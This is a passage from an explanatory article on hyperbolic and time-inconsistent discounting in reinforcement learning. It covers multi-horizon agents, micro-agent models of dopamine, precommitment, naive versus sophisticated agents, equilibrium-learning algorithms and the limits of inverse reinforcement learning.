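The corrected agent has the same fault only at the first step, because 0 raised to the power of any later time step is 0. The correction therefore removes a numerical error as well as the inconsistency. A fairer baseline would approximate the hyperbola more closely and keep the same fixed weights throughout.

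The results are also ordinary game returns (with clipped rewards), whereas the corrected agent maximises hyperbolically discounted returns from the start of the episode. A higher score therefore does not directly measure how well either agent achieves its own objective. An agent that becomes more patient during a game could score higher simply because many Atari rewards take a long time to reach.

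### Learning many horizons but acting on one

Multi-Rainbow avoids the inconsistency because it always chooses actions using the value estimates for the same γ. Its other heads help train the shared features. If its value estimates were exact, its later choices would agree with its earlier ones.

Moghimi and colleagues found that an agent of this type beat the single-head exponential agent in 30 of 50 games, with a median gain of 9.6%. Better features may not explain all of this gain, because the agent also acts on a longer horizon. Based on the printed spacing of the discount factors, its acting head has a γ of about 0.9985 and an effective horizon of about 670 steps, compared with 100 for the single-head agent.

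Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, also learns with many discount factors. It was the first agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. It trains a family of policies, each with a discount factor and a level of exploration. At the start of each episode, a separate rule picks one policy, favouring those that have recently earned high undiscounted scores while still trying the others.

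The agent keeps the chosen discount factor γ until the episode ends. γ may differ from one game to the next, but the agent does not abandon a plan partway through a game because γ has changed. Changing γ between episodes is therefore less likely to cause such reversals than blending several discount factors with fixed weights at every step.

In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) let the mixture change within an episode. Their agent learns a table of values for each of several discount factors, and a small network weights the tables according to the current state. The agent trains all the tables on its actual policy, so their values describe the same future behaviour.

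They tested it on three grid tasks in turn: collecting scattered rewards, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and reaching a jackpot before a deadline and then collecting smaller rewards. In the first two tasks, the weights mostly settled on discount factors that also worked well alone. The agent earned between 36 and 40 points per episode, about as much as an agent using the best single discount factor for each task.

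Results on the third task were less clear. The agent learned to collect the 36-point jackpot with every seed but often missed some of the remaining 4 points. The published breakdown covers nine of the ten seeds. In four, the agent settled on discount factors that do well in this task alone, and in five it gave more weight to worse ones. The method also does not yet adapt to a new task entirely unaided, since Samiei and colleagues reset the exploration and learning rates at each switch and chose a learning rate for each task.

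Weights that depend on the state could bring back the reversal at the fork. If the network put most of its weight on γ = 0.9 at the start and on γ = 0.5 five steps later, the agent would set out for the 10 and then take the 6. But the network learns its weights by reducing the error in an undiscounted Bellman equation. If every table were exact, putting all the weight on a table with γ = 1 would remove that error and make the agent's preferences consistent. The shorter horizons are useful because the tables are not exact, so a reversal would be a side effect of learning, not what the network is trained to produce.

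## Agents that foresee their own change of plan

An agent whose preferences will change can learn how it will act after the change. If its initial value estimates reflect that behaviour, it can avoid a choice that it would later make badly by its current preferences, or give up some reward to have that choice removed. A neuroscience model that predates the Atari agent with many discount factors by ten years works this way.

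### Many small learners and one vote

Brief changes in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, closely match the one-step prediction errors of reinforcement learning. But the algorithms behind this comparison normally discount future rewards exponentially, which animals do not do. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) reconciled these algorithms with animal discounting by building an agent from many small learners, called micro-agents.

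Each micro-agent has its own table of state values and its own discount factor, drawn at random from between 0 and 1. Every micro-agent estimates the value of each action's result at its own discount factor, and the agent averages these estimates. Once it has stopped exploring, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's average estimate. As with the Atari agent's heads, averaging over evenly spread discount factors gives hyperbolic discounting with k = 1.

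Kurth-Nelson and Redish measured the agent's discounting from its choices alone, using a method from animal experiments. They had the agent choose repeatedly between two levers that gave different rewards after different delays, and looked for the delay at which it chose both equally often. Suppose the rewards are 6 and 10. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 is indifferent when the 10 arrives about 4.8 steps after the 6, however distant both are. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 will wait only 0.67 steps longer for the 10 if the 6 is immediate, but 4 steps longer if the 6 is five steps away. The simulated agent followed the hyperbolic pattern.

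The agent discounts hyperbolically across several states only if its micro-agents keep separate value tables. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared a single state that lasts ten steps with a chain of ten one-step states. The two should reduce a reward's value equally. If the micro-agents share one table, each step of the chain halves the value, because their average discount factor is 1/2. The agent then discounts exponentially, and a reward ten steps away keeps 1/1,024 of its value instead of 1/11. If they keep separate tables, each micro-agent compounds its own discount factor, and the average stays hyperbolic.

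The micro-agents learn from the moves that the whole agent makes. Each micro-agent's table therefore holds the value of the whole agent's actual behaviour, discounted at that micro-agent's rate, rather than the value of what it would do if it chose the moves alone. The difference matters when the agent can choose which options it will have later.

### Learning to remove a temptation

Precommitment means giving up a future option in advance, as people do when they put money into a retirement account with withdrawal penalties. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) review their simulations of precommitment. The agent first chooses between two states. One leads to a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and the other leads only to the larger reward.

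Suppose the agent can choose between two roads, each five steps long. One leads to a fork where the agent can take a reward of 6 immediately or a reward of 10 two steps later. The other leads only to the 10, which also arrives two steps after the road ends. From the start, the road without a choice is worth 1.25, while the road to the fork is worth only 1.0 if the agent will take the 6 there. The micro-agents learn these values from experience, so the agent comes to favour the road without a choice.

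If each micro-agent instead assumed its own favourite action at the fork, the average would be too high, as it can be with the Atari agent's heads. The road to the fork would then seem worth 1.30, so the agent would take it and end up with the 6.

Of the four hyperbolic learning models that Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested, only the micro-agents could precommit. The other three discount hyperbolically only over a single transition or where the agent has no choices. A model that restarts its discount curve at each transition carries back the values from the fork, which are 6 for taking the smaller reward and 3.33 for waiting for the larger one. A five-step transition to the fork divides both values by six. The smaller reward still has the higher value at the start, 1.0 against 0.56, so the agent has no reason to commit to waiting.

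Even the micro-agents need enough time between the commitment and the temptation. When choosing between the 6 and the 10, a hyperbolic agent prefers the 10 only if it is more than 3 − 1/k steps from the fork. This threshold is 2 steps for k = 1 and 2.8 steps for k = 5. When k is below 1/3, the agent would wait at the fork anyway and does not need to commit. Consistent with this, impulsive agents in the simulations were very sensitive to the extra time and, given enough of it, had the strongest preference for commitment, while patient agents had a mild preference at best.

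A larger and later reward also strengthens the case for commitment. Suppose we replace the 10 with a reward of 20 that arrives five steps after the fork. At the fork, the 20 is worth 3.33, just as the 10 was, so the agent is equally tempted to take the 6. But from the start, the 20 is worth 1.82, while the 10 was worth 1.25.

The result depends heavily on how the agent weights distant rewards. Without the micro-agents whose discount factors are above 0.89, the agent would slightly prefer the 6 even from the start (0.56 to 0.55) and would not commit. Kurth-Nelson and Redish make the same point with the measured discount curves of two people, whose best-fitting hyperbolas were nearly identical. They considered a choice between $100 at once and $150 a day later, with a chance to commit six days earlier. The model predicted that one person would commit and the other would avoid committing, but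 these choices were not observed. In 2012, researchers had shown precommitment in animals but had no established laboratory test for it in people.

The micro-agents learn to commit from the rewards that follow each choice, so they do not need to predict explicitly that their plans will change. People may work differently, and Kurth-Nelson and Redish also consider that the brain may have a planning system that predicts what a more impulsive system will do and acts first. They leave open how far human precommitment depends on such predictions.

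### Different time horizons in the rat brain

If brains contain something like the micro-agents, different circuits should discount at different rates. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found this in the striatum, which helps guide value-based decisions. They recorded dopamine in three parts of the striatum while rats heard tones that signaled a possible food pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds.

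In all three parts of the striatum, tones that signaled earlier food produced larger responses. In the ventral striatum, the response to the 0.6-second tone was only slightly smaller than the response to immediate food, while in the dorsolateral striatum it was much smaller. Mohebi and colleagues estimated that discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral part and slowest in the ventral part, whether they fitted exponential or hyperbolic curves. The ventral part also tracked past rewards over the longest period.

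This supports separate predictions with separate horizons, but not any particular way of combining them. In the delay test, each tone signaled one possible reward, so the rats never chose between a small early reward and a large late one. Mohebi and colleagues do not address how the brain reconciles conflicting predictions, and they leave open whether people and animals grow impatient near a reward because circuits with short horizons gradually take control.

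### Two trades that leave a naive agent poorer

Foresight also determines whether someone else can profit from a hyperbolic agent. Suppose an agent with k = 1 owns a ticket for the reward of 6 at step five, and a trader owns a ticket for the reward of 10 at step seven. At the start, the agent values the tickets at 1.0 and 1.25, so it will pay up to 0.25 to swap. At step five, it values the 6 at 6 and the 10 at 3.33, so it will pay up to 2.67 to swap back.

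The agent then holds the ticket it began with and has paid up to 2.92 in fees. This is a loss even by the agent's original valuation. Valued from the start, a fee at step five counts for a sixth of its amount, so the two fees cost 0.25 + 0.44 = 0.69, compared with a ticket worth 1.0.

Only a naive agent falls for this, because it makes the first trade believing it will keep the 10. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would swap back and, after the second fee, have the equivalent of 3.33 at step five. That is worth 0.56 from the start, so it keeps its original ticket. If the trader adds a contract that forbids swapping back, the sophisticated agent will pay up to 0.25 for the 10 and the contract together. A committed agent buys the 10 without a contract and doesn't swap back, because it keeps using its initial weights, which value the 6 less than the 10.

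| Agent | First swap, for just under 0.25 | Swap back, for just under 2.67 | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts | Accepts | The 6, minus both fees |
| Sophisticated, no contract | Declines | Does not arise | The 6 |
| Sophisticated, with contract | Accepts | Cannot accept | The 10, minus the first fee |
| Committed | Accepts | Declines | The 10, minus the first fee |

This works only if the trader can supply the 10, take it back, and trade with the agent at both moments. The trader must also know roughly how steeply the agent discounts, because the first swap works only while the 6 is more than two steps away and the second only once it is closer. The agent must have something to pay with, and no rival trader can be offering the swap back for less. Each pair of tickets allows only one round, because the agent never goes back to preferring the 10.

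If an agent learns the value of its own actual behaviour, as the micro-agents do, then with repetition its value for the first swap will come to include the second fee, and it will begin to decline that swap. An agent with a constant γ and a wrong estimate at the fork could also lose money on two such trades, but correcting the estimate would end the losses.

### A game between successive selves

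Lattimore and Hutter describe sophisticated behaviour as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses a single action and values rewards using the agent's discount weights at that step. In their example, the agent at step one weights rewards at steps one, two and three by 2, 1 and 2. At step two, it weights rewards at steps two and three by 3 and 1.

| Course of action | Rewards at steps one, two and three | Value at step one | Value at step two |
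|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | |
| Go on, then stop | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on twice | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it expects to get 9, but it then stops at step two and gets 5 by its original weights. A sophisticated agent works backwards. It predicts that it would stop at step two, so it compares 8 for stopping now with 5 for continuing, and stops immediately.

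The sophisticated agent would do better if the reward for stopping at step two were 1 instead of 3. To the player at step two, stopping would then be worth 3 and going on would be worth 6. The player at step one could therefore go on, knowing that the player at step two would too, and get 9. If an agent maximises one fixed sum of rewards, cutting a reward never increases the sum it can get. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of cases to prove that no single list of discount weights can reproduce everything a sophisticated agent does.

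A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player would gain by changing its own action while the others keep to the policy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the distant future counts for almost nothing. They first end the game at a fixed date and solve it backwards. As they move that date later, some sequence of these solutions converges to a policy, which is an equilibrium of the endless game.

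There can be several equilibria. For example, the agent with a two-step horizon forever puts off collecting rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on when it is naive. When it is sophisticated, it has exactly two equilibria, one in which it collects at any odd step and one in which it collects at any even step. A player who is due to collect gains nothing by waiting, because the next player would wait too, and the reward after that lies beyond the horizon. The agent gets 1/2 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 in the second. Both are better than the naive agent's zero, but the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one to play.

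Even when there is only one equilibrium, it can be poor by the first player's standard. The player who chooses at the fork between 6 and 10 takes the 6, although the first player would prefer the 10. A sophisticated agent avoids wasting fees and expecting rewards it won't get, but it still doesn't get the 10 unless it can bind itself to that choice. It must also know exactly how it will discount at every later step. Lattimore and Hutter see the choice between equilibria as another reason to give agents time-consistent discounting.

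### Learning a plan and keeping to it

A committed agent has an easier problem, because it maximises one fixed sum of rewards. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) solves this problem for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives an immediate reward full weight and a reward t steps away a weight of σγᵗ, where σ is an extra factor between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent at the fork values the immediate reward of 6 at 6 and the reward of 10, two steps away, at 0.5 × 0.9² × 10 = 4.05. At any earlier step, σ applies to both rewards, so the agent prefers the 10.

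From the start, σ reduces all later rewards equally, so their relative weights are exponential. The best committed plan is therefore one special first action followed by the ordinary best policy for γ. To find the first action, the algorithm learns ordinary Q-values and combines them with the immediate reward:

quasi-hyperbolic value = (1 − σ) × immediate reward + σ × ordinary Q-value

Eshwar proves that both sets of values converge to the correct ones with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the algorithm stores the values in a table, and the step sizes shrink in the standard way. The algorithm samples every action in every state each round, which usually requires a simulator.

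The test problem was a shop with room for two items, with σ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. The algorithm found the known best plan. Under that plan, a shop with an empty shelf orders one item on the first day but two on any later day. A naive agent would treat every day as the first, so with an empty shelf it would always order one item and intend to order two next time. The committed program avoids this by using a separate rule after the first step. Committing this way is much easier than it is for most people, but it works only if nothing later resets the program to its first-day rule.

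### Searching for an equilibrium

Equilibria are harder to compute because each player's best action depends on what later players do. Cao and Wang use policy iteration, which alternates between choosing better actions under the current values and recalculating the values for the new policy. They add a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ, so that the policy spreads probability across actions and changes smoothly.

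The method provably converges exponentially fast to the only equilibrium of the problem with the bonus if discounting is strong enough. The policy it reaches is close to an equilibrium of the original problem. A smaller λ brings the policy closer but makes the condition on discounting harder to meet. In a test on six states with an equal mix of discount factors 0.85 and 0.10, the changes from one round to the next shrank roughly exponentially.

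With weak discounting, the method can cycle forever. In Cao and Wang's counterexample, the agent can stay in a state at a cost of 2 per step, leave permanently at a cost of 6, or choose any probability of leaving. It weights the future by an equal mix of discount factors 0.99 and 0.01, so a cost one step away counts half as much as an immediate one.

If the agent expects to leave at the next step, staying now costs 2 + 6/2 = 5, so it stays. If it expects to stay forever, staying costs about 101, so it leaves. Policy iteration alternates between these two responses and never converges to the problem's equilibrium, in which the agent leaves with a probability of just under one half at each step.

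The example also shows why randomness can be necessary. If the agent could only stay or leave, it would not be an equilibrium for every player to stay or for every player to leave. Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem still holds, because their policies may depend on elapsed time as well as the current state.

Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, learn deterministic policies in continuous time. They add correction terms to the reward that account for how the agent's later standards differ from its present ones. The actor then solves an ordinary control problem with the corrected reward, and the critic re-estimates the corrections for the new policy. Guo and colleagues prove that the repeated estimates of the corrections converge, but not that the whole algorithm reaches an equilibrium.

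The algorithm was tested on two investment problems with known solutions. In the first, an investor weighs expected wealth against its variance, and the learned policy closely matched the true equilibrium after 10,000 episodes. This was a fairly easy test, since the algorithm was given formulas of exactly the right form and had to find only the coefficients. In the second, a fund tracks a market index and discounts with a mix of two exponentials. The learned policy again closely matched the theory, but it varied more between runs than a policy for ordinary exponential discounting.

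*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) presents a method that does not use a critic. It simulates what follows from a given moment, measures delays from that moment, and calculates how the return would change if the state at that moment changed slightly. It then uses the result to choose the action. Ko and Huh prove that the chosen actions stay close to an equilibrium if the starting policy nearly satisfies the equilibrium condition, the estimates are accurate, and further technical conditions hold. They report that the method is more accurate and stable than critic-based methods on problems with hyperbolic discounting, but it requires a differentiable simulator.

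### What an observer can infer from behaviour

At the fork, the naive agent and the sophisticated agent both take the 6, and so would an exponential agent with γ below about 0.775. To tell the three agents apart, an observer needs to see a choice made before the fork.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and exercising brings a benefit of 30 one step later. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A committed agent joins and exercises, a naive one joins and goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins.

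An observer can identify an agent's type from its behaviour only if the observer already knows the rewards. An exponential agent that finds exercise unpleasant enough also never joins a gym, and one that enjoys owning a membership card might join and go home. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from behaviour, so it requires an assumption about the agent's type.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents that do not discount exponentially, an observer generally cannot learn enough about the rewards to identify the best policy, even with the right assumption about the agent. Neither more data nor a better algorithm would help, because the agent's behaviour does not contain the missing information.

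This can happen at the fork. Suppose the observer knows that k = 1 and how the agent's probability of choosing an option increases with the option's value. From how often the agent takes the early reward, the observer can work out that the agent values it 2.67 more than waiting. Early and late rewards of 6 and 10 would give this difference, since 6 − 10/3 ≈ 2.67, but so would rewards of 4 and 4, since 4 − 4/3 ≈ 2.67. If the rewards are 6 and 10, the agent has changed its mind, because it preferred to wait when it was five steps away, whereas if they are 4 and 4, it preferred the early reward all along.

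This ambiguity would be harmless for an exponential agent with a known γ, because such an agent ranks the options the same way at the start and at the fork. To find out whether the hyperbolic agent originally preferred to wait, the observer would have to offer it the swap at the start.
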